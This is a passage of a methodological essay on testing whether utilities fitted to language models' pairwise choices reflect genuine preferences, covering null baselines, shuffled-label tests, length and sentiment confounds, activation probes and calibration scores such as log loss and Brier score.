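For category averages, ρ is the square root of the share of variance that lies between categories. If that share is half, the averages order 75% of pairs correctly. At 80% of the variance they order 85% correctly, and at 90% of the variance they order 90% correctly. (These figures ignore noise in the answers, which would lower them.)

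A fit that clearly beat the category averages would show that the model also ranks options within categories, for example among policies or among sums of money. If the fit barely beat them, its high accuracy would come mostly from broad judgements, such as that curing diseases is better than owning a kayak. Those judgements could still be real preferences, but 500 fitted utilities would give a false impression of detail, and a claim about how the model ranks two similar policies would need separate support.

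### Borrowed rankings

Utilities fitted to one model can also be used to predict another model's choices. This is a demanding comparison because their parameters are not adjusted to fit the second model's choices. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) points out that a theory whose parameters are fixed at a single value makes one prediction and is as restrictive as a theory can be.

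Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as the models become more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. Borrowed utilities should therefore do best on the most capable models, which also have the highest held-out accuracy. A separate experiment in the same paper gives an idea of how well they could do. Mazeika and colleagues told a language model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each role. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. By the formula for random pairs, the utilities of the simulated Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would order about 94% of pairs the same way, and those of the simulated Sanders and Trump about 54%.

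Borrowed utilities can thus be about as accurate as many published fits to a model's own answers. If they predicted GPT-4o's choices as well as utilities fitted to its own answers, those choices would be just as orderly, but the fit would not be evidence of values peculiar to GPT-4o. The order might instead come from training data that many models share.

A ranking based on human opinion would be an even more informative comparison. Most people prefer a cure for a disease to a government shutdown, and a system that only predicted popular opinion would produce well-behaved utilities without having any preferences of its own. The nearest available figure is the 73.2% agreement between Llama 3.1 8B, before it was retrained, and the simulated citizens' assembly.

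That figure has limits as a baseline. Another Llama model played the citizens, so the figure measures agreement between two related language models as much as agreement with people. Only six simulated citizens voted on each question, so the majority is noisy, and a ranking fitted to all the votes together might well predict more. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, so the result can't be carried over to GPT-4o.

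The comparison with human opinion matters most for the paper's more alarming findings, such as Mazeika and colleagues' report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Most people would not endorse that preference. Overall held-out accuracy is poor evidence for it, because a fit could get nearly all of its score from choices that any decent person would make and still be wrong about the preferences that most people would reject. Better evidence would be the fit's accuracy on the pairs where its prediction differs from the human ranking.

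The fit should also be compared with a ranking by a single feature of the text, such as the number of characters. That ranking too would produce no cycles, so only a direct comparison of predictions can rule it out.

### Shuffled labels

Another way to build a null model is to start from the real answers and scramble the one factor that is supposed to explain them. If predictions get worse, that factor was helping to predict the answers. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach for shoppers. It treats random behaviour as the default hypothesis and requires evidence that a shopper comes close to maximising utility, whereas the usual tests assume that shoppers maximise utility until a contradiction turns up.

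Ajayi and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of this kind on language models. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write three less desirable and three more desirable versions of each. They call each set of seven versions, including the original, a *ladder* and each version a *tier*. They paired each tier with the same 30 comparison statements, which makes 7 × 30 = 210 pairs per ladder. A language model chose between the options in each pair 20 times, ten in each order, at temperature 0.

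For each ladder, Ajayi and colleagues used a random 80% of the pairs for fitting and kept 20% for testing, or 168 and 42 pairs. All 20 answers for a pair went to the same side of the split. They then fitted a logistic regression:

P(ladder outcome chosen) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γc)

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, t is the tier from 1 to 7, and α sets the general level. The slope β is the change in log-odds for each one-tier increase. The term γc is a *fixed effect*, a separate number for each comparison statement c that captures how easy that statement is to beat.

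This is a Bradley–Terry model, because the log-odds equal the utility of the ladder outcome, α + β(t − 4), minus the utility of the comparison statement, −γc. The only added restriction is that the seven utilities on a ladder must lie on a straight line.

Ajayi and colleagues measured success by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. Suppose one answer is drawn at random from those in which the language model chose the ladder outcome, and another from those in which it chose the comparison statement. The AUC is the probability that the regression gave the first answer the higher predicted chance of choosing the ladder outcome, with ties counting as half. Random predictions score 50% and perfect ordering scores 100%. GPT-4o's 92.0% is an accuracy, so the AUC scores from this test can't be compared directly with it.

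They then shuffled the tier labels at random among the 210 pairs, leaving each pair's answers and comparison statement in place, refitted the regression, and scored it on the same test pairs. They did this 200 times for every ladder. A ladder's p-value is the share of shuffles that scored at least as well as the real labels, with one added to the numerator and denominator so that it is never zero. Because they tested about 100 ladders per model, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the ladders that pass at or below 5%.

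Across 16 model configurations, the average AUC was 91.8% with the real tiers and 66.4% with shuffled ones. About 95% of ladders passed.

The shuffled average is well above 50% because shuffling destroys only the information about tiers. The regression can still use the identity of the comparison statement, and some statements are much easier to beat than others. Suppose a ladder's outcomes win 80% of the time against half of the statements and 20% of the time against the other half, whatever the tier. A regression that used only the comparison statement would have an AUC of 80%. Comparing 91.8% with 50% would therefore attribute to the tiers predictive power that comes from the comparison statements.

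The size of this effect varies a lot between models, as these selected results show. The last column gives the improvement over the shuffled tiers as a percentage of the largest possible improvement.

| Model | AUC, real tiers | AUC, shuffled tiers | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 96.1 | 75.7 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 94.2 | 75.9 | 76 |
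| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 91.3 | 72.9 | 68 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, without reasoning | 89.1 | 52.6 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, without reasoning | 85.4 | 61.5 | 62 |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 79.4 | 59.2 | 50 |
| Average of all 16 configurations | 91.8 | 66.4 | 76 |

Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 has an AUC five points higher than Nemotron 3 Super's, but the tiers account for about the same share of the possible improvement in both. Opus scores higher mainly because the comparison statement alone predicts so many of its choices. GPT-5.4 also scores higher than Nemotron, but its tiers contribute less.

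The share of ladders that pass is a poor measure of the effect's strength. Of the 16 configurations, the GLM-4.5 base model, which has had no training as an assistant, has the lowest AUC but the highest pass rate, at 99%. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest AUC but the lowest pass rate, at 85%. If an outcome beats the same statements at every tier, tier can predict little about the choices, so even a model whose choices are very orderly may not pass.

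The test is good evidence that the models respond to differences between versions of the same outcome, and that this response carries over to new pairings. Shuffled data are a more demanding comparison than coin flips because they keep the stable differences between comparison statements. But nearly every tier and comparison statement in the test pairs also appears in the fitting pairs, so the models are still being tested on familiar material.

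However, a model that reliably chose the worse versions would also pass, because the regression can fit a negative slope as easily as a positive one. This seems to have happened with the GLM-4.5 base model, whose choices Ajayi and colleagues report as showing a strong trend in the wrong direction. Counting only ladders with a positive slope would fix this problem, but a ladder could still pass with several tiers out of order. Ajayi and colleagues use a stricter measure to look for such reversals.

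## Choice rules based on wording that fit equally well

In these experiments, a language model reads two short texts and picks one. The fitted utilities might reflect what the texts describe, or they might reflect a *surface rule*, a way of choosing based on features of the wording, such as its length or the presence of particular words. Held-out accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, because a utility model will fit the choices produced by any consistent way of scoring texts.

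### Why any score will fit

Suppose that a chooser gives each text x a score f(x) and picks the option with the higher score. Any two texts have either equal or unequal scores, so the chooser's preferences are complete. If f(x) > f(y) and f(y) > f(z), then f(x) > f(z), so the preferences are also transitive, and f is a utility function. With enough comparisons, the fitted utilities will rank the texts in the same order as f and predict every held-out choice except ties. This is true whatever f measures, including the number of words, the share of vowels, the text's place in alphabetical order or a weighted mixture of dozens of such features.

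The argument holds only if each text's score is independent of the other option and of the text's position in the prompt. Some surface rules break this condition. For example, a chooser might pick the longer text if it is longer by at most five words, and the shorter text otherwise. Given texts of three, seven and ten words, this chooser picks seven over three, ten over seven and three over ten, which is a cycle. A good fit is therefore evidence against such rules, but not against rules that score each text separately.

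Adding noise doesn't help. Suppose that a chooser favours longer texts, and that each extra word adds a fixed amount k to the log-odds of choosing a text. If w(x) is the number of words in x, then:

log-odds of x over y = k · w(x) − k · w(y)

This rule is a Bradley–Terry model in which each outcome's score is k times its word count. With normally distributed noise, the same chooser would fit a Thurstonian model with equal variances. The table applies the rule, with k = 0.3, to five outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used.

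| Outcome | Words | Score | Chance of beating the asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| You receive $500,000. | 3 | 0.9 | 23% |
| Global poverty rates decline by 10%. | 6 | 1.8 | 43% |
| An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation. | 7 | 2.1 | – |
| A US federal government shutdown occurs due to budget disagreements. | 10 | 3.0 | 71% |
| The United States implements a national carbon tax to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. | 13 | 3.9 | 86% |

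This chooser picks the asteroid over the money about three times in four, yet it passes every test of fit. Even if researchers never compared the carbon tax with the asteroid, the fitted model could predict the result from other pairs. The shutdown beats the asteroid 71% of the time, and the tax beats the shutdown 71% of the time, so each comparison has log-odds of 0.9. The model adds these to get 1.8 and predicts that the tax will beat the asteroid 86% of the time, which is the true rate. It predicts the probabilities correctly as well as the winners. Because 86% is higher than 71%, these choices also pass the strictest of the usual transitivity tests for noisy choices. If researchers collected 20 answers for each of the ten pairs and gave half credit for ties, someone who knew only the word counts would predict about 97% of the majority labels.

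A chooser who cared deeply about poverty and asteroids would also fit well, because it too would give each text a score. Since we would expect a good fit from either chooser, we need other evidence to tell which one a language model resembles.

### Scales where nothing is preferred

In a real example, Chawla and colleagues asked their seven models which city had the larger population, for every pair from a list of 50 American cities. They then estimated how many separate rankings were needed to account for each model's answers. One ranking was enough for Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, and very nearly enough for Qwen 3.6 35B. The other four models' answers required more.

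The scale fitted to Gemma 4 31B's comparisons of cities measures how large the model takes each city to be, not whether it prefers New York to Denver. One ranking was enough to fit those answers, and also its answers about which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The number of rankings therefore doesn't show whether answers reflect a moral view or remembered census figures. By Chawla and colleagues' measure, the most orderly answers in the study were Qwen 3.6 35B's comparisons of cities. Even the answers that needed only one ranking contained small violations of transitivity beyond what noise would explain, so the single scale is an approximation for both cities and moral choices.

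Such a scale need not be accurate. OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life also fitted a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model with partial knowledge may alternate between several rankings, while a model without it follows a single uninformative one.

The city question asked about population, and the fitted scale measured population. This is some reason to expect a question about preference to produce a scale of preference, but only if the model answers the question as asked. It might instead predict popular opinion or estimate which answer would sound right from a helpful assistant, and consistent answers of either kind would also form a scale.

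Simple properties of an option can also influence answers to questions that do ask for a preference. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and fictional cities, using 50 wordings of the question and presenting each pair in both orders. The models picked the larger number in 70% to 79% of comparisons. They also favoured prime numbers and names that begin with a vowel. The length of a baby name made little difference, but the models tended to avoid longer city names.

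These items give a model almost nothing else to go on, so surface features can affect its choices more than they would in a choice between money and an asteroid. But the tendency to pick larger numbers is relevant to findings about trade-offs. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how models trade one group's lives against another's by using outcomes that combine a quantity with a good. They found that fitted utility rises smoothly with the logarithm of the quantity. A chooser that simply liked larger numbers would also produce rising curves, but not different curves for different countries, so this tendency can't explain the whole result. A simple check would be to use outcomes in which people die, since a larger number of deaths should lower the utility.

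The forced-choice format can also create a scale. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare human lives from different countries. Its answers formed a hierarchy of countries when it had to favor one side, but it consistently valued the lives equally when it could answer "neutral". Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely constructs the preferences. As Mazeika and colleagues argue, however, a model may deny a preference that its choices reveal, so the neutral answers could instead reflect training not to voice such a ranking. The hierarchy alone therefore doesn't settle whether GPT-4o values some lives more than others.

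### How other fields found the shortcut

Researchers in language processing met the same problem in tests of *natural language inference*, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. It got 67% of the answers right on a widely used dataset, when it should have done little better than guessing, which gets about a third right. The people who wrote the contradictions had often used negation words, and the classifier had learned to spot them. A test that hides the information that ought to matter is called a *partial-input baseline*.

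Length caused a similar problem for reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers human raters will prefer and then guide a language model's training. Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that a reward for length alone could reproduce most of the improvement from such training. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical questions, the preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, and higher Bradley–Terry scores went with worse results on the criteria most important for safety. A scale can therefore summarise preferences between answers but give higher scores to answers that are worse on the quality a reader hopes it measures.

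The direction of length bias varies, so researchers have to measure it each time. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) relates a model's choices between two answers to the ratio of their word counts, holding the user's profile and the pair of writing styles fixed. The model slightly favoured the shorter answer. Increasing an answer's length relative to the other by one standard deviation of the length ratio lowered the log-odds of choosing it by 0.09 to 0.16, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 46–48%. An effect this small would explain very little of the model's behaviour.

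*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge whose preferences were consistent but suspect. The judge, an ensemble of language models, compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story by a model trained to reason at length and one by a model without that training. It preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 pairs, while seven human readers did so in only 55% of their votes. The judge scored each story separately and the higher score won, so its preferences had to be transitive. Its scores for how engaging a story was had a correlation of −0.70 with average sentence length, and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. This correlation doesn't establish that sentence length affected the scores, and the human readers are a weak standard because they agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. But five versions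 of the judge all leaned the same way, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed a problem.

### Tests that separate wording from content

The most direct test is to write a short and a long version of each outcome and vary which outcome gets the long one. "You receive a horse" has four words. "You receive a horse, which is to say that a horse is given to you" has 15 words but adds no information. Researchers would compare the long version of the horse outcome with the short version of the kayak outcome, then swap the lengths. The length chooser described above would pick the horse 96% of the time in the first comparison and 4% of the time in the second. A chooser that responded only to content would choose the same outcome in both.

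The crossed design also measures a partial effect of length. Suppose the log-odds are the sum of a difference in value and a length effect of k per word, and padding adds d words to either outcome. Moving the padding from one outcome to the other then changes the log-odds by 2kd, so dividing the observed change by 2d gives k. The main difficulty is writing padding that adds no information. For example, expanding "an apartment" to "a fully furnished apartment in New York City" adds words but also makes the outcome more valuable.

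Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, used a related design with 20 models. They offered each model two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other, and required the model to carry out the one it chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At the same output length, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, and the gap was larger in more capable models. A general liking for short tasks can't explain this gap by itself, because it would apply to both kinds of task.

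A second kind of test keeps the wording and changes the meaning. Consider these two outcomes:

- Doctors find a cure before the virus spreads.
- The virus spreads before doctors find a cure.

The two texts contain exactly the same words. Any rule that counts words, measures length, adds up how pleasant the words are or averages how common they are must give both texts equal scores, and so predicts a tie. A model that reliably chose the first would be responding to something that none of these rules measure. It might still be following a crude rule about word order, such as preferring texts that begin with a pleasant word, so a convincing test would need many pairs with different structures.

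Gambles make it easy to write pairs of options that use the same words but differ in value. A 90% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of nothing becomes much worse if the two percentages are swapped, though every word and numeral is still there. Mazeika and colleagues fit utilities to gambles and found that in more capable models, the utility of a gamble is closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. This counts against a rule based only on length, because a text that describes two possible results is usually longer than a text that describes either one, and so would tend to rank above both. It counts less against a rule that averages the pleasantness of the words. Accuracy on gambles with swapped percentages would distinguish that rule from expected utility.

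Researchers can also look for surface rules in utilities that they have already fitted, with a regression such as:

fitted utility = a + b₁ · length + b₂ · sentiment + b₃ · numerals + b₄ · word frequency + error

Here *sentiment* is a score for how positive or negative the words are. If the four features together explained 30% of the variance in utilities, they would order about 68% of random pairs correctly, by the formula used for category averages. The regression is even more useful if it works for outcomes left out of the fitting entirely, which ordinary fitted utilities cannot predict. This would be the partial-input baseline for utilities, since the predictor is given only the features that a chooser with real values should ignore.

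If these features predicted choices poorly, that would be strong evidence against rules based on them, but good predictions would be ambiguous. Descriptions of disasters use gloomy words, and outcomes that benefit many people tend to contain large numerals, so the utilities of a chooser who responded only to content would also correlate with sentiment and numerals. Similarly, many baby names that begin with a vowel, such as Olivia and Amelia, are fashionable, and the models that Blumer and colleagues studied preferred names that were popular in 2020. Blumer and colleagues therefore report regression coefficients as well as simple win rates, but warn that a regression can shift weight from one correlated feature to another.

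Even an arbitrary ranking will correlate with some features by chance. When Blumer and colleagues ranked the numbers at random three times, the larger number won 41%, 48% and 55% of comparisons. The models' rates of 70% to 79% are well above this range, but a win rate of 57% for a feature might be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues ran a regression of this sort on choices between questions to answer, using 15 features that the models themselves had labelled. The models preferred well-written questions and avoided obscene ones, with odds of roughly 14 to 1 against an obscene question when the other features were equal. Wording may therefore influence choices even when the model has to do the work it chooses. But a badly written question may also be harder to answer well, in which case avoiding it is a sensible preference about the task. Comparing well and badly written versions of the same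 question would help separate these explanations, especially if the bad version were ugly but clear. Wang and colleagues also caution that features correlated with their labels could be causing the preferences.

### What the checks on *Utility Engineering* exclude

Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities are stable across languages, phrasings and option labels, which is good evidence against several surface rules. A preference for particular English words would not explain similar choices in Korean, and a preference for the letter A would not explain similar choices when the options are labelled "Red" and "Blue".

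However, each check changed all the outcomes in the same way, so a choice rule based on any feature that kept the outcomes in the same relative positions would pass. Length is one such feature, since the carbon tax sentence is longer than the kayak sentence in French and Arabic as well as in English. If the outcomes' lengths in two languages had a correlation of 0.95, the utilities of a chooser who scored texts by length would have the same correlation. Numerals also stay almost the same in translation. Placing a long passage about software before the question does not change the difference between the two options either. To rule out length, the checks would have to change it for some outcomes and not for others.

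I doubt that length explains much of GPT-4o's behaviour. If the model favoured longer texts, it would choose a government shutdown over $500,000, and if it favoured shorter ones, it would choose an asteroid over a carbon tax. Sentiment is a much stronger alternative explanation because it mostly leads to the same choices as sensible values. A model that favoured positive words over negative ones would reject the asteroid and accept the apartment in New York in every language. Sentiment would also explain why fitted utilities are so similar across models, since the models all learn from text in which "devastation" is a negative word.

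The two explanations predict different choices when a good outcome is described in negative words, or a bad outcome in positive ones. For example, a word-by-word sentiment rule would tend to rank "A dictator celebrates a triumphant victory" above "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", even though the decline in poverty is better news. The list used by Mazeika and colleagues contains at least one outcome of this kind, the decline in poverty. A researcher could begin by comparing its fitted utility with the sentiment of its words, but would need many more such outcomes for systematic evidence.

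### Evidence from the models' activations

Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that utility representations exist within the models. They used linear probes to estimate utilities from a model's internal activity, and the probes predicted choices better in deeper layers and in larger models.

The probes show that the activations contain enough information to recover the fitted utilities, but this would also be true if the model followed a surface rule. If a model chose by length, for example, its fitted utilities would be proportional to word count, and a probe trained on them would succeed if the activations encoded word count. The improvement with depth is mild evidence against the crudest rules, because simple facts about the words should be available in early layers too. It is little evidence against a rule based on sentiment, which a model may have to work out from several words.

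A better control would be to train probes for length, sentiment and numerals, remove those directions from the activations, and measure how well the utility probe still works. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses controls of this type in a study of risk. It defines 12 directions in a model's activations from contrasts in wording, such as instructions to turn over "many cards" or "few cards", or to answer a neutral question with a small number. Adding these directions shifted the model's self-reports and behaviour far more than adding random directions did. A direction that has a larger effect than a random one may therefore represent something quite different from its label.

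*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that probes detect more than wording. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between tasks, fitted a utility for each task, and trained probes to predict the utilities of 4,000 of them. On separate tasks, the predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, which corresponds to ordering about 83% and 89% of random pairs correctly. When the researchers withheld a whole topic at a time, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. Unlike the usual held-out accuracy, these figures measure success on new items.

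Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on the output of a separate program that turns text into numbers representing its content. This baseline is demanding because those numbers encode far more than length or sentiment and may already capture some of what makes a task attractive. The probes trained on the models' own activations still did better, and their lead was larger on new topics.

In a further experiment, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks fixed but prompted Gemma to play an evil character. They measured the probe's score for harmful tasks minus its score for benign tasks on the same topics. This difference was −4.52 for the ordinary assistant and +1.15 for the evil character. A fixed rule about the tasks' wording would not have reversed. With the text-based probe, the difference was −3.23 for the assistant and −1.01 for the evil character, so that probe still scored the harmful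 tasks lower. The comparison isn't decisive on its own, because the character's instructions are also text, and the text-based probe did reverse in a different experiment, in which the prompt told the model to lie.

Finally, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. Gemma chose the task with the added direction between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the change, while a random direction had no effect. The probe's direction therefore probably plays some part in the choice, although a sentiment direction would have been a more informative control than a random one. The same method produced no comparable effect in Qwen. In both models, the direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than liking a task, perhaps good and bad in general,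 or agreement.

### Where a surface rule becomes a value

A defender of fitted utilities could accept most of this and still ask what more evidence is needed. Suppose a model ranks the cure above the outbreak in seven languages, whether the text is long or short and its words cheerful or gloomy. Calling this "only sentiment" would require "sentiment" to mean "how good the described situation is", and a model that responds to that is at least responding to content.

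The line could be drawn by whether the score depends on the text or only on what the text describes. Let m(t) be the state of affairs that text t describes. The fitted utilities are about outcomes if the score has the form

f(t) = v(m(t))

for some function v. Two texts that describe the same outcome should then receive the same utility, however different their wording. Texts that differ in meaning should be able to receive different utilities, however similar their wording. The padded horse tests the first requirement and the reordered cure tests the second. Real models will meet both only approximately, and people would too, so the useful figure is how much of the variance in utilities comes from wording once the outcome is fixed. If rewording a typical outcome moved its utility by a tenth of the usual gap between two outcomes, the content claim would be in good shape for most pairs and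 still doubtful for close ones.

Word-by-word sentiment fails this test, but a judgement of whether the whole sentence is good news can pass it. So can an estimate of a city's population, because it depends on which city the text names, not on the wording. Passing the test therefore shows that the scale concerns the outcomes, but not that it measures preference. Varying the chooser, as Gilg and colleagues did, helps to test for preference. A model playing an evil character should still rate New York as larger than Denver, but its choices should change. Gemma's scale for tasks did shift in this way, so it looks less like a fixed description of the tasks than like an evaluation that depends on the character the model is playing.

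## Whether the predicted probabilities are right

Even if fitted utilities rank outcomes by their content, the gaps between the utilities may be wrong. Researchers can test the gaps by comparing the probabilities that the utilities imply with how often the language model picks each outcome. Held-out accuracy doesn't test the gaps, because it depends only on the order of the utilities.

Suppose a language model picks the kayak over the horse 70% of the time. One fit gives the kayak a 70% chance and another gives it 99%. Both predict the kayak, so both get 70% of the answers right. But in a Bradley–Terry model, the first fit puts the two utilities 0.85 apart and the second puts them 4.6 apart.

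### Scores for probabilities

*Log loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the fit gave to the answer that occurred. Lower is better. If the language model picks x over y with frequency f and the fit predicts p, the log loss for that pair is:

log loss = −f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p)

With f = 0.7, a prediction of 0.70 has a log loss of about 0.61, and a prediction of 0.99 has a log loss of about 1.39. Predicting 50% every time has a log loss of 0.69. The overconfident fit therefore does much worse than a coin flip, although the two fits are equally accurate. Nearly all of its loss comes from the answers in favor of the horse, each of which has a log loss of 4.6.

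The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which counts as 1 if x wins and 0 if it loses. The prediction of 0.70 scores 0.21, the prediction of 0.99 scores 0.29, and the coin scores 0.25.

The Brier score also splits into parts that help to diagnose a bad result. Sort the N predictions into groups that share the same probability. Group k contains n_k predictions of p_k, and the event occurs with frequency o_k in that group and o overall. Then:

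Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is the *reliability*, which is zero if the probabilities match the frequencies. The second is the *resolution*, which is larger if the predictions separate likely events from unlikely ones. The third is the *uncertainty*, which depends only on the data.

Suppose every pair has a favourite that wins 70% of the time, and the data file lists the favourite first in half of the pairs. The event being predicted is a win for the outcome listed first, which happens half the time, so the uncertainty is 0.25. Both fits have a resolution of 0.04 because both separate the pairs where this outcome wins 70% of the time from those where it wins 30%. Their scores differ only in the reliability term, which is zero for the 70% fit and 0.29² ≈ 0.084 for the 99% fit.

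A *reliability diagram* plots o_k against p_k. A fit is *calibrated* if the points lie on the diagonal, so that predictions of 70% come true 70% of the time. The *expected calibration error* is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_k/N)|p_k − o_k|

The calibration error is 0 for the 70% fit and 0.29 for the 99% fit. In practice, predictions rarely repeat, so researchers group similar ones. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a study of language models as judges of other models' answers, uses ten groups of equal size and treats an error above 0.07 as a breakdown of calibration. A low error is not enough by itself. In the example, a fit that predicted 50% for every pair would have a calibration error of zero but no resolution.

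Predicted probabilities should be compared with choice frequencies rather than majority labels. *DualEval* (2026), which ranks AI systems, found calibration errors of 0.01 to 0.03 on held-out comparisons when the targets were probabilities. When it rounded the same targets to a win or a loss, the errors rose to between 0.07 and 0.16. Rounding makes correct predictions look too cautious. If an option is chosen in 70% of answers, it will win the majority of 20 answers about 95% of the time, so a perfect prediction of 70% would seem far too low.

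*McFadden's pseudo-R²* compares the fit with a null model that ignores the options and predicts the overall base rate for every question. With LL for the log-likelihood, which is minus the total log loss:

pseudo-R² = 1 − LL(fit) / LL(null)

A pseudo-R² of 1 means the fit gave every answer a probability of 100%, and a score of 0 means it did no better than the base rate. With a base rate of one half, the 70% fit scores 0.12 and the 99% fit scores −1.00. No fit could score higher than 0.12 with that chooser. If the favourite won 90% of the time, the highest possible score would be 0.53. Like accuracy, pseudo-R² has a ceiling that depends on how noisy the choices are, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a poor fit.

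### Fits that report both kinds of score

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) contains good examples of accuracy and probability scores diverging. Marks and Vollberg asked nine models to choose between a sure amount of money and a 50:50 gamble, and fitted several formulas for how a chooser might value money. Each formula has one to four parameters, far fewer than a table of 500 utilities, so overfitting is not a concern even though they describe no held-out set.

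For Llama 4 Maverick, the expected-utility formula predicted 59% of the choices correctly and had a pseudo-R² of −0.17. The published likelihoods imply a log loss of about 0.66 per choice, which is better than a coin flip but worse than the 0.56 for the base rate, a rule that gives the sure amount a 75% chance every time. That rule would also have predicted about 75% of the choices correctly. The formula can do worse than the base rate because it has no term for a general preference for the sure option.

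For GPT-4o mini, the same formula had an accuracy of 72% but a pseudo-R² of only 0.004. For Kimi K2.5 in a stock-trading task, two formulas each predicted 84.4% of the choices, but their pseudo-R² values were 0.28 and 0.42. The two scores can even rank fits in opposite orders. For Gemini 3 Flash, adding a parameter to the formula lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.0% but raised the pseudo-R² from 0.70 to 0.71.

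Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, fitted a similar model to choices between hotel rooms. They gave each language model 240 pairs of rooms that differed in price, view, floor and four other features. The pseudo-R² was 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the base rate is about one half, these scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 77%, 87% and 95% for the chosen room. Reusens and colleagues deliberately used no held-out set, because they wanted to explain the choices rather than predict new ones.

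The fitted weights imply how much each model would pay for each feature. A high pseudo-R² did not guarantee that these amounts were stable. GPT-4o's implied price for a harbour view was HK$116 a night with the rooms in one order and HK$365 with the order reversed. Gemini's were HK$264 and HK$241. The view had little influence on GPT-4o's choices, so an error in the view's weight hardly affected the overall fit but changed the implied price threefold.

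### Claims that depend on distances

Some uses of fitted utilities need only the order of the outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* compares a model's work for outcomes in the top third of its ranking with its work for those in the bottom third, so it doesn't matter if the gaps between utilities are wrong. But claims about the strength of a preference depend on accurate probabilities. If a fit predicts 99% where the true rate is 70%, a mild preference will look overwhelming.

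Even two reasonable formulas can give different probabilities for strong preferences. Suppose that x beats y 95% of the time and y beats z 95% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model then predicts odds of 361 to 1 that x beats z, while a Thurstonian model with equal variances predicts about 2,000 to 1. Both models predict the same winner for every pair, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

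In a Thurstonian model with separate variances, the difference in means doesn't measure the strength of a preference by itself either, because the probability also depends on the variances. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the unit of utility is arbitrary. It therefore makes little sense to call one language model's preference twice as strong as another's because the fitted difference is twice as large. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly warns that its Bradley–Terry ratings cannot simply be subtracted across separate fits.

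Miscalibration also distorts claims about indifference. An overconfident fit makes a nearly indifferent model look decided, and an underconfident one does the reverse. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* measures a model's decisiveness as the average distance of the predicted probabilities from one half, over all 124,750 pairs. It asks the model about at most a tenth of those pairs, so the result relies mainly on predictions for pairs the model was never asked about.

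Exchange rates are more complicated. Mazeika and colleagues estimate them by fitting a curve to the utilities of different quantities N of each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two goods have the same slope a, and the first good's intercept b is higher by d, then one unit of the first is worth e^(d/a) units of the second. With d = 2.3 and a = 1, the rate is 10. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 Christian lives for the life of one atheist.

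Doubling every utility doubles both d and a, so it leaves the exchange rate unchanged. A fit can therefore predict probabilities that are far too extreme and still give the right rate, provided that it exaggerates all the utility gaps by the same factor. An uneven error can change the rate a lot. With d still at 2.3, a slope of 2 would give a rate of about 3, and a slope of 0.5 would give about 100.

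Uneven errors are quite likely here. The slope depends on how a model compares ten lives with 1,000 lives from the same group, and a capable model will probably pick the larger number every time. Such answers show that the gap in utility is large, but not how large. Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curves fit the utilities very closely, and they drop goods for which the fit is poor. The close fit is some evidence against a badly warped scale, but they fit the curves to utilities that the choice model has already estimated, so the fit doesn't test whether the gaps match the choice rates.

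A more direct check would be to have the model choose between one atheist's life and 3, 10 or 30 Christian lives, and find the number at which its choice rate crosses one half. That number depends only on which option the model chooses more often in each comparison, so finding it requires no assumption about distances.

### When nearly every answer is the same

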